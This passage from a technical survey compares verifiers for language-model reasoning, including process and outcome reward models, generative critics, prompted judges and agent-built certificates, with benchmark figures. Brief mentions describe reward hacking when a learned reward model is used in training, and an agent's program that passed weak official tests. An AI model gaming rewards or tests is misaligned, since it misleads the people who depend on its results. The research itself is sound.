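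The minimum avoids this problem but doesn't reflect how many steps are doubtful. The mean can be high even when one step is almost certainly wrong. A solution with nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.05 has a mean of 0.90, so it would beat the three-step solution.

If each score already covers every step so far, as in the work of Uesato and colleagues, multiplying the scores counts uncertainty about earlier steps repeatedly. Scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.86 mean that the full solution is correct with probability 0.86, but their product is 0.74. The last score is also the right choice when the scores are values, because it uses the most information. Gan and colleagues use the last score for cumulative scores.

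Lightman and colleagues used the product of the step scores, while Wang, Li and colleagues used the minimum. The choice made little difference for the PRM trained on PRM800K. In an appendix to the first version of *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues report that the product solved 78.2% of 500 problems and the minimum 77.6%, a difference of three problems. They also note that the product is slightly biased against long solutions.

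How the step scores are combined mattered more in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, published by Alibaba's Qwen team in January 2025. PRMs trained on rollout labels selected solutions best when using the last step's score, while those trained on human labels or a language model's judgements did better with the product or minimum of the step scores. This fits the two meanings of a step score, because rollout labels measure value and the other two kinds are meant to measure correctness.

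### Finding the first error

Best-of-N accuracy is a poor test of whether a PRM detects wrong steps, because it measures only whether final answers are correct. The Qwen team found that generators often produced right answers with flawed reasoning, and that a PRM's best-of-N score was inflated if it failed to penalise such solutions. In several existing PRMs, the lowest-scoring step was often the one that stated the answer. When the lowest step score is used as the score for the whole solution, such a PRM mostly evaluates the answer, as an ORM does.

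The team traced much of the problem to rollout labels, which mark a wrong step as good whenever the completer still reaches the correct answer. To fix this, the team also had a language model judge each solution, and trained only on solutions where the judge and the rollouts placed the first error at the same step.

ProcessBench, which the Qwen team released in December 2024, directly tests how well a model locates errors. It contains 3,400 solutions in which human experts have marked the first wrong step, if there is one. The PRM's prediction is usually the first step that scores below a threshold. The benchmark measures accuracy separately on solutions with and without errors and reports their harmonic mean, F1. A PRM that never reports an error gets 100% on the error-free solutions and 0% on the rest, so its F1 is zero.

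Jia and colleagues trained process reward models (PRMs) on the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, using labels from different methods. PQM trains a PRM to rank a solution's steps by value, and it requires an estimate of where the first error is.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 59.2 | 31.1 | 12.7 | 8.1 | 27.8 |
| OmegaPRM | 44.8 | 37.1 | 22.9 | 18.4 | 30.8 |
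| Implicit PRM | 45.2 | 36.3 | 23.5 | 25.1 | 32.5 |
| PQM | 55.7 | 43.9 | 28.5 | 24.5 | 38.1 |
| Learnable credit assignment | 65.7 | 48.7 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 40.2 |

All five do much worse on the olympiad-level problems of the last two sets than on GSM8K. The new method has the highest average, but PQM beats it on the two hardest sets. The average also slightly overstates the new method's lead, because Jia and colleagues chose α by the method's score on the MATH part of the benchmark.

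PRMs with better labels score much higher. Gan and colleagues' method averages 65.8 with a 4-billion-parameter model, and the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on its filtered labels, reached 73.5 in January 2025. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their approach still trails PRMs trained on human step labels. It nearly matched such a PRM in one test, but for that test they derived the outcome labels from the human step labels, which removes lucky solutions like E from the data.

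Training a model to locate errors requires different labels from training it to choose solutions. Gan and colleagues trained their model on each kind of label separately and tested it on both tasks. The best-of-N figures are averages over six generators and pools of 8 to 128 solutions to MATH-500 problems.

| Training labels | Best-of-N accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 72.0% | 58.3 |
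| Outcomes only | 74.2% | 56.2 |
| Both | 74.4% | 65.8 |

Adding step labels to outcome labels helped little in choosing a solution. In best-of-N, the Qwen team's PRM, which used both, reached 74.1%, while an outcome-supervised value model of the kind Yu and colleagues introduced, trained for the same comparison, reached 73.9%. An ordinary PRM trained on the human step labels reached only 69.1%. For finding the first error, using both kinds of label was far better than using either alone.

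The ordinary PRM did worst on solutions from a DeepSeek model trained to reason at length. A single sample from that model was right 51.6% of the time, but the solutions this PRM selected were right only 46.0% of the time, worse than picking at random. Such models often correct their own mistakes, and PRM800K contains no labels after the first error. The new method reached 63.3%, but modelling how mistakes get corrected can't explain most of that gain, since the simpler value model reached 62.4%.

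Learnable credit assignment also gave modest best-of-N gains, which varied with the generator. With 64 samples from Mistral-7B on MATH-500, it raised accuracy from 22.8% with a majority vote to 35.4%. With the much stronger Qwen2.5-7B, it raised accuracy from 70.6% to 71.4%, a difference of four problems. Averaged over three generators and three pool sizes, it scored 55.2%, compared with 53.8% for Math-Shepherd's labels and 50.2% for a majority vote. The implicit PRM (49.6%) and OmegaPRM (46.1%) both scored below the vote.

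### Wrong steps with high scores

In January 2025, DeepSeek listed PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts in the report on R1, its first widely used reasoning model, and gave three reasons. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to decide whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, using a learned PRM as the training reward leads to reward hacking, and retraining the PRM complicates the whole process. *VeriGate* (2026) raises the same concern about relying on PRMs as the main reward. DeepSeek's verdict was about training, and the same report says that PRMs are good at reranking a model's top answers and can help guide search.

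A related weakness is that PRMs accept too many wrong steps, which makes selection less reliable. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM on PRMBench, where the model must judge every step. The PRM accepted 95% of the correct steps but also 69% of the incorrect ones. By the earlier formula for filters, acceptance multiplies the odds that a step is correct by only about 1.4.

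They trace the bias partly to unbalanced training data. In PRM800K, 73% of the steps are correct, but only 14% of the solutions are correct throughout. This imbalance was almost inevitable because Lightman and colleagues favoured solutions with wrong answers, and a solution labelled up to its first error supplies several correct steps and only one incorrect step. A PRM trained on each step separately can keep its loss fairly low by scoring most steps high.

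Agrawal and colleagues' method, PRISM, trains on pairs instead. Each pair has the same opening followed by a correct and an incorrect next step. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss from preference learning, which depends only on the difference between the two scores. PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs. The researchers expanded this to about 220,000 by also using later steps from the same solution as wrong next steps. These later steps are relevant and may be true, but they come too early. As a result, the PRM may learn to give low scores to solutions that legitimately skip a step.

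PRISM cut the share of incorrect steps accepted from 69% to 47%, but also cut the share of correct steps accepted from 95% to 87%. A pass now multiplies the odds that a step is correct by about 1.9, which is still weak evidence. A stricter threshold on the old PRM would also have accepted fewer incorrect steps, but it would not have changed which solution best-of-N selects. Agrawal and colleagues report that PRISM has a better trade-off across thresholds, and higher accuracy in best-of-N and guided search on mathematics and code. Their MATH-500 test used only 100 of the 500 problems.

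PRMs trained on mathematics make further kinds of error on other tasks. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du et al., 2026) applied three of them to a system that analyses data by writing and running code. Selecting solutions with any of the three gave better results than a single attempt, but none beat a majority vote. The PRMs accepted steps that ran without an error message but did the wrong thing. In one case, the system reported that it had drawn a risk zone on a map, but the saved image did not show it. The PRMs also gave low scores to useful exploration, such as guessing a column name, getting an error and learning the file's real structure from that error.

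Qiu and colleagues responded with a PRM that can run code to check a step's result and has a separate label for mistakes the system can still correct. The 4-billion-parameter PRM improved best-of-N results by 7.2% on ScienceAgentBench and 11.3% on DABStep, two data analysis benchmarks.

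## What changes when the verifier reasons in text before it scores?

Most of the reward models described so far read a solution once and output a number, so they use the same amount of computation on an obvious error as on a subtle one. A generative verifier first writes a critique, where it can reread the problem or redo a calculation, and then gives a verdict such as Yes or No.

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, give an example from GSM8K. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and pays $10 a month for Netflix, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each before a 20% discount for buying both. The solution overlooks the word "each", counts $8 for the pair instead of $16, and concludes that Tim saves $42 instead of $34. A discriminative verifier scored this solution 0.999. The generative verifier recalculated the price of the pair, found the discrepancy and scored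 the solution 0.0015.

### From a written verdict to a score

Best-of-N needs a number to rank the candidates, and a bare Yes or No would leave many of them tied. Just before the verifier writes its verdict, however, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The score is the share that goes to Yes, averaged over K critiques of the same solution:

s = (1/K) Σₖ Pₖ(Yes) / [Pₖ(Yes) + Pₖ(No)]

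Here Pₖ is the probability after the k-th critique. Zhang and colleagues use P(Yes) alone, which is nearly the same if the model gives almost no probability to other words.

Critiques are sampled randomly, so they can disagree. Suppose solution A wrongly answers 36, and three critiques of it lead to shares of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.05. The first critique missed the error and the other two found it. A's score is the average of the three shares, 0.35, but with only the first critique it would have been 0.9.

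Averaging over several critiques reduces the effect of random errors but can't correct a mistake that most of them make. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, a solution simplifies the equation of a line incorrectly. The critiques' average score was 0.438, so many of them must have missed the error or left the verdict in doubt. The discriminative verifier did worse, giving the incorrect solution 0.827.

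A model can also give its Yes or No without a critique, as Jain and colleagues' execution-free verifier does. Zhang and colleagues found that verifiers of this kind worked about as well as discriminative ones, or slightly better. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the reasoning rather than from expressing the score as the probability of a word.

Generative verifiers can judge outcomes or steps. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes three output formats. The first is a single Yes or No for the whole solution, the second is a verdict on each step followed by a final verdict, and the third adds a written rationale before each step's verdict.

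### Training on critiques with the right verdict

Right-or-wrong labels are enough to train an ORM, but training a generative verifier also requires example critiques. Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro critique solutions to GSM8K training problems, and discarded every critique whose verdict contradicted the known label. This filter is weak, because a guess between Yes and No is right half the time. If half the critiques are sound and the other half are guesses, a third of those that pass the filter are guesses.

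To get better critiques, the team also showed Gemini a reference solution, which could be any sampled solution with the right answer. They left the reference out when they trained the verifier, since none would be available at test time. The verifier learned to predict the critique and verdict one token at a time. A second term in the loss trained the same network to write correct solutions. This made it a better verifier, although too much solution data made it worse.

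With a 9-billion-parameter verifier, best-of-N raised the accuracy of Gemini 1.0 Pro on GSM8K from 73% to 93.4%. The same verifier, trained only on grade-school problems, raised accuracy on MATH from 28% to 44.6%. The next table shows accuracy on the mathematics parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, with verifiers also trained only on grade-school problems. It separates the benefit of having any verifier from the benefit of the critique.

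| Subject | One sample | Discriminative verifier | Generative verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

Selecting with a trained verifier provides most of the gain over a single sample, even without critiques. Writing critiques adds another 0.5 to 3.5 points, and it helps more on the harder subjects.

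Later work started from models that already reasoned at length. One example is ThinkPRM, which Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Process Reward Models That Think*. They sampled critiques of PRM800K solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model, and kept only those that were reasonably short and matched the human label on every step. This filter is much stricter than matching a single Yes or No. A critic that guessed at random would have a 1 in 256 chance of matching every label on an eight-step solution, although one that called every step correct would match on every error-free solution.

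The team trained ThinkPRM on only 1,000 critiques, which used about 8,000 step labels, and compared it with discriminative PRMs trained from the same base models on all 712,000 labels. ThinkPRM beat them by up to 8 F1 points on ProcessBench. Although trained only on mathematics, it was also better at selecting solutions on subsets of the GPQA science questions and LiveCodeBench, by 8% and 4.5% respectively.

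These results show that step labels are a poor measure of what a verifier has learned. The base model could already check mathematics, and the critiques seem largely to have taught it to do so in an orderly way and then stop. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained more than 70 F1 points from brief training on a thousand examples, which is unlikely to have taught it that much mathematics. The share of outputs without a readable verdict also fell sharply.

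*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds code execution to the verifier's reasoning. For each step of a solution, the verifier writes an analysis and a short program, runs the program and reads the output before giving its verdict. Its critique can therefore rest on a computed result, although the program may still test the wrong thing.

The team used rollouts to estimate the chance of success before and after each step, and labelled a step good if the chance after it was at least 0.8 times the chance before. A step that cuts the chance from 0.75 to 0.50 has a ratio of 0.67 and counts as bad, although a Math-Shepherd-style hard label would accept it. A reasoning model then wrote critiques of the same solutions, and the team discarded any solution where the model's verdict on a step disagreed with the rollout label. This removed about 51% of the data and left 23,000 problems with critiques.

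The 7-billion-parameter GenPRM outscored the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter discriminative PRM on ProcessBench by averaging several critiques per step. The 1.5-billion-parameter version beat a prompted GPT-4o, whose average score was 61.9.

### Prompted judges and the problem of ties

A prompted judge, the borderline case between parametric and non-parametric verifiers, writes the same kind of critique without being trained to do so. The difference can be small, as ThinkPRM shows: training on 1,000 critiques is enough to turn a prompted judge into a parametric verifier.

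Prompted judges have practical faults. Khalifa and colleagues found that changing a few words of the instruction could change a judge's F1 by three or four points. Some judges solved the problem themselves instead of checking the solution, and others repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues' trained verifiers outperformed a prompted Gemini 1.0 Pro, even though they were built on weaker models.

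Better general models have weakened the case for training a verifier. In the ProcessBench results that Zhao and colleagues list, a prompted o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, averages about 88, compared with 73.5 for the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM.

In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to improve a prompted judge without training it. They used Terminal-Bench V2, which has 89 tasks that an agent (a language model that acts through tools) carries out by typing commands into a computer. Each candidate is the record of an agent's whole run. When a judge gave each run a whole-number score, 27% of comparisons between two runs were ties.

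Their method uses the probabilities of all the scores, where an ordinary judge reports only the most likely one. Suppose a judge gives one run a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, and another run 90% and 10%. Both receive a 5, but their expected scores are 4.6 and 4.9. The full formula averages over C criteria, K repeated evaluations and G score levels:

R = (1/CK) Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(g) φ(g)

where p(g) is the probability of level g for that criterion and evaluation, and φ(g) is its numerical value. The main experiments use 20 levels, 8 evaluations and 3 criteria. For coding tasks, the criteria ask whether the run meets all the requirements, whether its output has the expected form and whether its logs are free of errors.

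One task shows what the expected score adds. The agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. The successful run waited five minutes for the original query to finish and then compared its output with the faster query's. The failed run compared them on an altered copy of the database. Kwok and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash evaluate this pair of runs 100 times.

| Score | Right run higher | Tie | Wrong run higher |
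|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely of 5 levels | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected score, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected score, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

Choosing by expected score gave the right run 77 times in 100, compared with 56 for the ordinary judge if a coin flip settled its ties. But the ordinary judge never scored the wrong run higher, and its ties showed that it couldn't separate the two. Choosing by expected score always produces a winner, and here the winner was the wrong run almost a quarter of the time.

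Each component helped a little in a broader test on pairs of runs with known outcomes. Using 20 levels instead of the coarsest scale raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%, and using 16 evaluations instead of one raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%. Each criterion alone reached between 75.2% and 76.4%, and all three together reached 78.3%.

The system picks a winner through a tournament. The judge compares two runs at a time, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between their rewards into the probability that one is better. Judges may favour whichever run comes first in the prompt, so in the opening round every run appears once in each position. The leaders become pivots, and the system then compares every other run only with them. With 20 runs and three pivots, this takes at most 74 comparisons, instead of the 190 needed to compare every pair.

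On Terminal-Bench V2, with five runs per task from GPT-5.5, the method raised accuracy from 83.1% for a single run to 86.5%. Oracle accuracy was 92.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues, the method chose among one run from each of three models. It raised accuracy from the models' average of 76.1% to 78.2%, and oracle accuracy was 84.4%. On MedAgentBench, where agents work with simulated patient records, selecting among five runs from Claude Opus 4.8 raised accuracy from 70.2% to 73.3%.

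These were the best published results on the benchmarks, but the gains from selection were modest. The method closed 38% of the gap to oracle accuracy on Terminal-Bench, or three tasks, and 25% on SWE-bench Verified. The best of the three SWE-bench models scored 76.8% on its own, 1.4 points below the method.

The fourth benchmark, RoboRewardBench, has no oracle accuracy because it doesn't involve a pool. The judge compares two videos of a robot following the same instruction and picks the one that shows more progress. The method was right on 87.4% of 500 pairs, compared with 70.8% for an ordinary judge built on the same model and 81.4% for the best reward model trained on robot data. A single evaluation reached 81.5%, so nearly all of the lead over the trained model came from repeating the evaluation.

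The method needs the probabilities of the score tokens, which the companies behind several leading models don't release. Kwok and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.5 write the analysis and Gemini 2.5 Flash read it and produce the score. With one evaluation, the pair was right on 80.1% of comparisons, while GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores were right on 74.9%.

### Evidence in place of scores

A judge that reads a record of a run can only assess what the agent wrote down. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* that the judge's scores are also too close together to justify choosing one run over another. They scored 180 runs from the 36 Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks that had both successful and failed runs. Of these scores, 139 were between 0.45 and 0.55, and the median gap between the two best runs for a task was 0.049.

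The small gaps are weaker evidence than they look. Sun and colleagues measured them with gpt-5.6-luna, whose token probabilities are unavailable, so they had to use a simplified version of the method. The tournament also compresses its scores. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives preferences only between 0.27 and 0.73. If the 180 scores are averages of such preferences, as their range suggests, a gap of 0.049 corresponds to about three of the 20 levels. Whether that is enough depends on how much the scores vary between evaluations.

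The objection that scores leave no evidence behind is harder to answer. A score of 0.53 doesn't tell a user what the judge checked. In the alternative that Sun and colleagues propose, several prompted models with separate roles build a certificate for each run:

1. One model breaks the run down into claims. Another derives the task's requirements from the task description without seeing the run, so that the agent can't lower the standard for its own work.
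2. A critic looks for missing or excessive requirements.
3. Other models propose a check for each requirement, carry it out in a copy of the computer as the agent left it, and review the result.
4. An ordinary program combines the results into one of five verdicts, from verified to refuted. A check that crashes or can't run never counts in a run's favour.

The system then returns the run with the best verdict. A language model still decides what to test, as with the model-written tests in earlier sections.

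| Selection method | All 89 tasks | 36 mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, simplified, gpt-5.6-luna | 74 | 24 |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, full, deepseek-v4-flash | about 78 | about 28 |
| Agent-as-a-Verifier, gpt-5.6-luna | 80 | 30 |
| Oracle | 86 | 36 |

Certificates solved six more tasks than the scoring method when both used the same underlying model, but only about two more than the full version of the scoring method, which used a different model. The grading may also have favoured certificates. Runs often tie because there are only five possible verdicts, and Sun and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the top-ranked runs succeeded, whereas a deployed system would have to return one of them.

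Certificates can catch errors that the benchmark misses. One task asked for a fast program to compute a matrix's dominant eigenvalue and its eigenvector. A candidate passed the official tests, which check only one random matrix of each size. The verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found a two-by-two matrix for which rounding made the program's answer wrong. Sun and colleagues call the program reward hacking, but its formula is valid in exact arithmetic, so it may just be a bug. Either way, the verifier was right to reject it, but a comparison based on the official grades counts the rejection as a mistake.

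The verifier chose badly on six tasks. On two, it trusted files that the agent had produced. On two others, it read an instruction too literally and rejected the only successful run. On the last two, it couldn't run the decisive check. Using a stronger model in every role fixed some errors on selected tasks, but the verifier still trusted the agent's own files and read instructions too literally.

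### Judging one's own solutions

Using the generator as its own judge is convenient because the system then needs only one model. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested when this works, using 37 open-weight models and nine benchmarks. They prompted each model to accept or reject its own solutions, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families. Their main measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the share of all solutions that are correct. It estimates how much accuracy would improve if the system resampled until the judge accepted a solution.

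Verifier accuracy can be misleading here. If a generator is right 90% of the time, a judge that accepts every solution is 90% accurate but has a gain of zero.

Among strong reasoning models, gains were smallest when a model judged its own solutions, larger when it judged those of other models in its family, and largest when it judged those of models from other families. Models that were better at solving problems more often accepted wrong solutions from themselves and from other models in their family. Lu and colleagues also compared the text of solutions from pairs of different models and found that judges accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were similar.

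Reasoning models may have already done much of the checking while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model misses an error when it checks its work while solving a problem, it will probably miss the error again in a second check.

These averages probably overstate the advantage of judging other families. A strong model that judges other families often scores solutions from weaker generators, which leave more room for improvement and may contain more obvious errors. A fairer test would compare judges on the same generator's solutions.

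Gains also varied by task and were larger on Sudoku, logic puzzles, GSM8K and AIME than on questions that depend on knowledge. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku grid quickly, but checking a fact about chemistry takes the same knowledge as stating it.

Self-verification has worked well when repeated many times. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025), Eric Zhao, Pranjal Awasthi and Sreenivas Gollapudi sampled 200 solutions per problem from Gemini 1.5 Pro and had the same model judge each one up to 50 times. This method solved eight of 15 problems from AIME 2024, compared with four for a majority vote. The model also compared its best solutions with each other, because a disagreement shows where to look for an error.

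With Gemini 1.5 Pro, larger pools made selection more accurate as well as raising coverage. A larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution that is clearly written and easy to verify. This is the favourable case in the analysis by Dorner and colleagues, where some correct solutions score above every wrong one. The Gemini result doesn't contradict that of Lu and colleagues, because the model was not trained to reason at length and so had more to gain from a separate check. But judging each of 200 solutions 50 times takes 10,000 critiques for one problem.

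### More samples or more critiques

If a critique is λ times as long as a solution, sampling N solutions and writing K critiques of each costs about

N(1 + λK)

times as much as one solution, assuming that the generator and verifier are the same size. With 32 solutions, 32 critiques of each and λ = 1, the cost is 1,056. A majority vote over the same solutions costs 32.

Claims of efficiency therefore depend on what the researchers count. Zhang and colleagues report that their generative verifier matched a discriminative one on MATH with 5 solutions instead of 32. With 32 critiques per solution, those five take as much compute under the formula as generating 165 solutions, if critiques and solutions are equally long. A discriminative verifier adds little to the compute for its 32 solutions, because it reads each one without writing anything. Fewer critiques may be enough, since on college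 mathematics a single critique per solution could already beat the discriminative verifier.

In *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025), Nishad Singhi, Hritik Bansal and colleagues compared generative verification with majority voting using the same amount of computation. Voting was better at most practical compute budgets. The generative verifier needed up to eight times as much computation to match it, and considerably more to do clearly better. As the budget grew, the best plan was to generate more solutions and more critiques, but to increase the number of solutions faster.

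This fits with the gains from voting leveling off after the first few samples. After that, critiques are a better use of extra compute than more votes on problems where the generator's most common answer is wrong.

Training can reduce the number of tokens a verifier needs for each critique. Khalifa and colleagues report that ThinkPRM beat a prompted judge built on the same model by 7.2% on part of ProcessBench when both had the same token budget for verification. Most of the prompted judge's accurate critiques took fewer than 3,000 tokens, while many of its inaccurate ones took 7,000 or 8,000.

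Agent tasks change the calculation because two successful runs rarely produce identical results, so there may be no vote to fall back on. A comparison is also cheap relative to a run. In the experiments of Sun and colleagues, one run took about three minutes, and each comparison by the scoring method took seconds. Even so, the first comparisons are worth the most. With 20 runs per task on Terminal-Bench V2, Kwok and colleagues report these results:

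| Selection method | Comparisons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One run, no selection | 0 | 52.6% |
| V1, an earlier pairwise method, smallest budget | 1,400 | 64.6% |
| Tournament with three pivots | 4,723 | 66.2% |
| Every pair | 13,111 | 67.4% |

The cheapest pairwise method achieved 12 of the 14.8 points that comparing every pair could add, with about a tenth of the comparisons.

Certificates take much longer, at tens of minutes for each three-minute run. Ten more runs might fit in the same time, but at least one of the five existing runs had already succeeded on 86 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. More runs could therefore raise that number by at most three, while better selection from the existing runs could solve up to 12 more tasks than the simplified scoring method did. For a generator that seldom produces a correct solution, more runs could be the better use of that time.

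## Which verifier picks best from the same set of solutions?

A verifier's accuracy depends partly on the generator, the problems and the number of sampled solutions. Most of the figures in earlier sections come from experiments that differed in all three, so a verifier that reaches 78% in one experiment isn't necessarily better than one that reaches 74% in another.

### What a fair comparison needs

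Every verifier should choose from the same pool of solutions, so that the test isolates the selection rule. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish this kind of test from an end-to-end test, which measures the whole system. They also ask researchers to state how a selector breaks ties and what it returns when no candidate qualifies. These details can change the result. In the six-solution example, a random pick among the solutions that pass the multiple-of-7 rule is sometimes wrong, while a vote among them always returns 42.

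Learned verifiers should also share a base model. If a PRM with 72 billion parameters beats an ORM with 7 billion, its larger size may explain the difference.

A verifier can improve on the majority vote only up to the oracle's accuracy. With 12 samples per GSM8K problem, Liu measured 96.7% accuracy for the vote and 97.9% for the oracle, so even a perfect verifier could have gained only 1.2 points over voting.

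The test also needs enough problems. Each year's AIME set has 30, so each problem changes the score by 3.3 percentage points, and Liu's 95% confidence interval for a vote that scored 36.7% runs from 20% to 53%. Giving both selectors the same problems helps, because the comparison then depends only on problems that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If one selector wins six such problems and loses none, the probability of that happening by chance is 1/64, or 1.6%.

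### Outcome and process models on the same base

The best-controlled comparison of ORMs and PRMs comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*. They trained four verifiers from the same base models and gave them the same pools of solutions: a discriminative ORM, a discriminative PRM, and a generative version of each. The generative PRM labels the steps in order, stops at the first one it labels wrong, and then labels the whole solution.

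For mathematics, the team trained the verifiers on PRM800K and tested them on GSM8K and MATH, with 16 solutions per question from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The discriminative PRM picked better solutions than the discriminative ORM, which did worse than a majority vote when its base model had 1.5 billion parameters. The generative verifiers beat the discriminative ones, and the generative ORM was slightly ahead of the generative PRM.

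The ORMs here had better training labels than usual. Lee and colleagues labelled a solution 1 only if human annotators had approved every step, so a solution like E would count as wrong. The discriminative PRM's lead in mathematics therefore can't come from the ORM being trained on solutions that were labelled correct because they reached the right answer despite faulty steps.

The order changed on MMLU-Pro, whose 14 subject areas include law, health and engineering. The verifiers were trained on about 84,000 solutions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote for 5,750 questions. On 2,063 other questions, the generative ORM did best overall and was not clearly worse than the others in any subject. The discriminative ORM and PRM performed about equally, and the generative PRM did worse than both. The pattern was the same for solutions from four other generators with 3 to 70 billion parameters. A revised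 version of the paper adds medical, legal and graduate-level science benchmarks and reaches the same conclusion.

Each verifier in these multi-domain results was trained only once, so small differences between their scores are weak evidence that one is better than another. The generative PRM's shortfall is less likely to be due to chance, because it appeared with every generator.

### Why step scores did worse outside mathematics

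Lee and colleagues offer several explanations, the first being that a PRM has more chances to make a mistake on a longer solution. If it has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each correct step, a fully correct solution passes 81% of the time with four steps but only 36% with 20.

They prove a related result about the logarithm of the score. Let Δ be the logarithm of the verifier's score minus the logarithm of the true probability that the solution is correct, and let T be the number of steps. For the discriminative PRM,

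E[Δ²] ≥ (σ² − 2γ)T

where σ² is the smallest variance that the error at any step can have, and γ limits how much errors at different steps cancel out. For the generative PRM with one sampled critique, the bound is (σ² + τ² − 2γ)T, where τ² is the extra noise from sampling. The corresponding result for both ORMs is an upper limit that does not contain T.

With σ = 0.1 and γ = 0, the logarithm of a discriminative PRM's score is typically off by at least 0.2 for a four-step solution and 0.5 for a 25-step one. Errors of that size put the score itself off by factors of about 1.2 and 1.6.

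The theorems rest on these assumptions:

- If the last step is correct, all earlier steps are correct.
- The PRM's score for a solution is the product of its step scores.
- Each step adds error with a variance of at least σ², and errors at different steps cancel only to a limited extent, so that σ² is greater than 2γ.
- The variance of an ORM's error stays below a fixed limit, however long the solution is.

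Much of the contrast comes from the last assumption. An ORM may also judge a 50-step solution less accurately than a five-step one, but the theorem assumes that its random error does not keep growing with solution length. The limit for ORMs also includes their average squared bias, which could be larger on long solutions.

The experiments don't match the second assumption, because the discriminative PRM used its lowest step score instead of the product of its step scores. According to the revised paper, the minimum, mean, product and last step's score gave nearly the same results. Errors don't build up in a mean as they do in a product, so if this buildup were the PRM's main problem, taking the mean should have helped more.

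Only the generative PRM's improvement over a majority vote had a statistically significant correlation with the average number of steps. Across the 14 subjects, the correlation was −0.61 for the generative PRM, −0.06 for the discriminative PRM, 0.32 for the discriminative ORM and 0.40 for the generative ORM. With 14 subjects, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 in size to be significant at the usual 5% level.

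A second explanation concerns solutions that contain a wrong step but end in the right answer. Lee and colleagues call these "aha" solutions, after the moment when a reasoning model detects its own mistake, and they make up 15.3% of the cases in ProcessBench. PRMs are usually trained on data that labels everything after the first error as wrong, and both PRMs did particularly badly on these cases. Moving from a 1.5-billion to a 7-billion-parameter base model made the ORMs better on them and the PRMs worse.

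This test grades the verifiers by the final answer, and the 15.3% can include solutions like E as well as genuine recoveries. So some of the PRMs' apparent failures may be correct judgements of the reasoning.

The ORMs used the reasoning in these cases and did not just recognise right answers. When the team replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions and kept the last step, the ORMs' accuracy fell sharply, and it fell further with the larger base model.

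The third explanation is noisy labels. People labelled the steps in PRM800K, but Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct labelled those in the MMLU-Pro data. It was instructed to find the first step that was false, hard to verify or unproductive. Such labels mix correctness with usefulness, as the instructions to human annotators often did. When Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some PRM800K step labels, the discriminative PRM's accuracy fell sharply, while the generative ORM and PRM were robust.

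Noise therefore doesn't directly explain why the generative PRM did so badly outside mathematics. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the filtering of its training critiques. The filter keeps a critique for the generative ORM if it matches one label, but a critique for the generative PRM must match every step label up to the first error. If a critic has an independent 90% chance of matching each label, its critique is kept 59% of the time when there are five labels to match and 12% of the time when there are 20. The filter left 171,780 critiques for the ORM and 94,156 for the PRM, whose set contained too few long solutions.

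The Wasserstein distance measures this mismatch as the average amount lengths would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. The distance between training and test solutions was 3.08 for the generative PRM and 0.53 for the generative ORM. The generative PRM also tended to produce smaller gains in subjects with a larger mismatch, with a correlation of −0.63. In mathematics, where human labels were cleaner, the generative PRM had the smallest mismatch of all. This suggests that better training data could make up some of its shortfall.

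Other evidence on PRMs outside mathematics is more favourable. *Evaluating the Role of Verifiers in Test-Time Scaling for Legal Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that VersaPRM, a discriminative PRM, beat ORMs of the same size at choosing whole solutions to multiple-choice legal questions. VersaPRM's training data is the main source of the MMLU-Pro data that Lee and colleagues used. Their comparison is the better test of ORMs against PRMs because they gave the verifiers the same base model and training questions, while the legal comparison matched them only by size. On the legal questions, verifiers helped less as generators became stronger, and a majority vote often did about as well.

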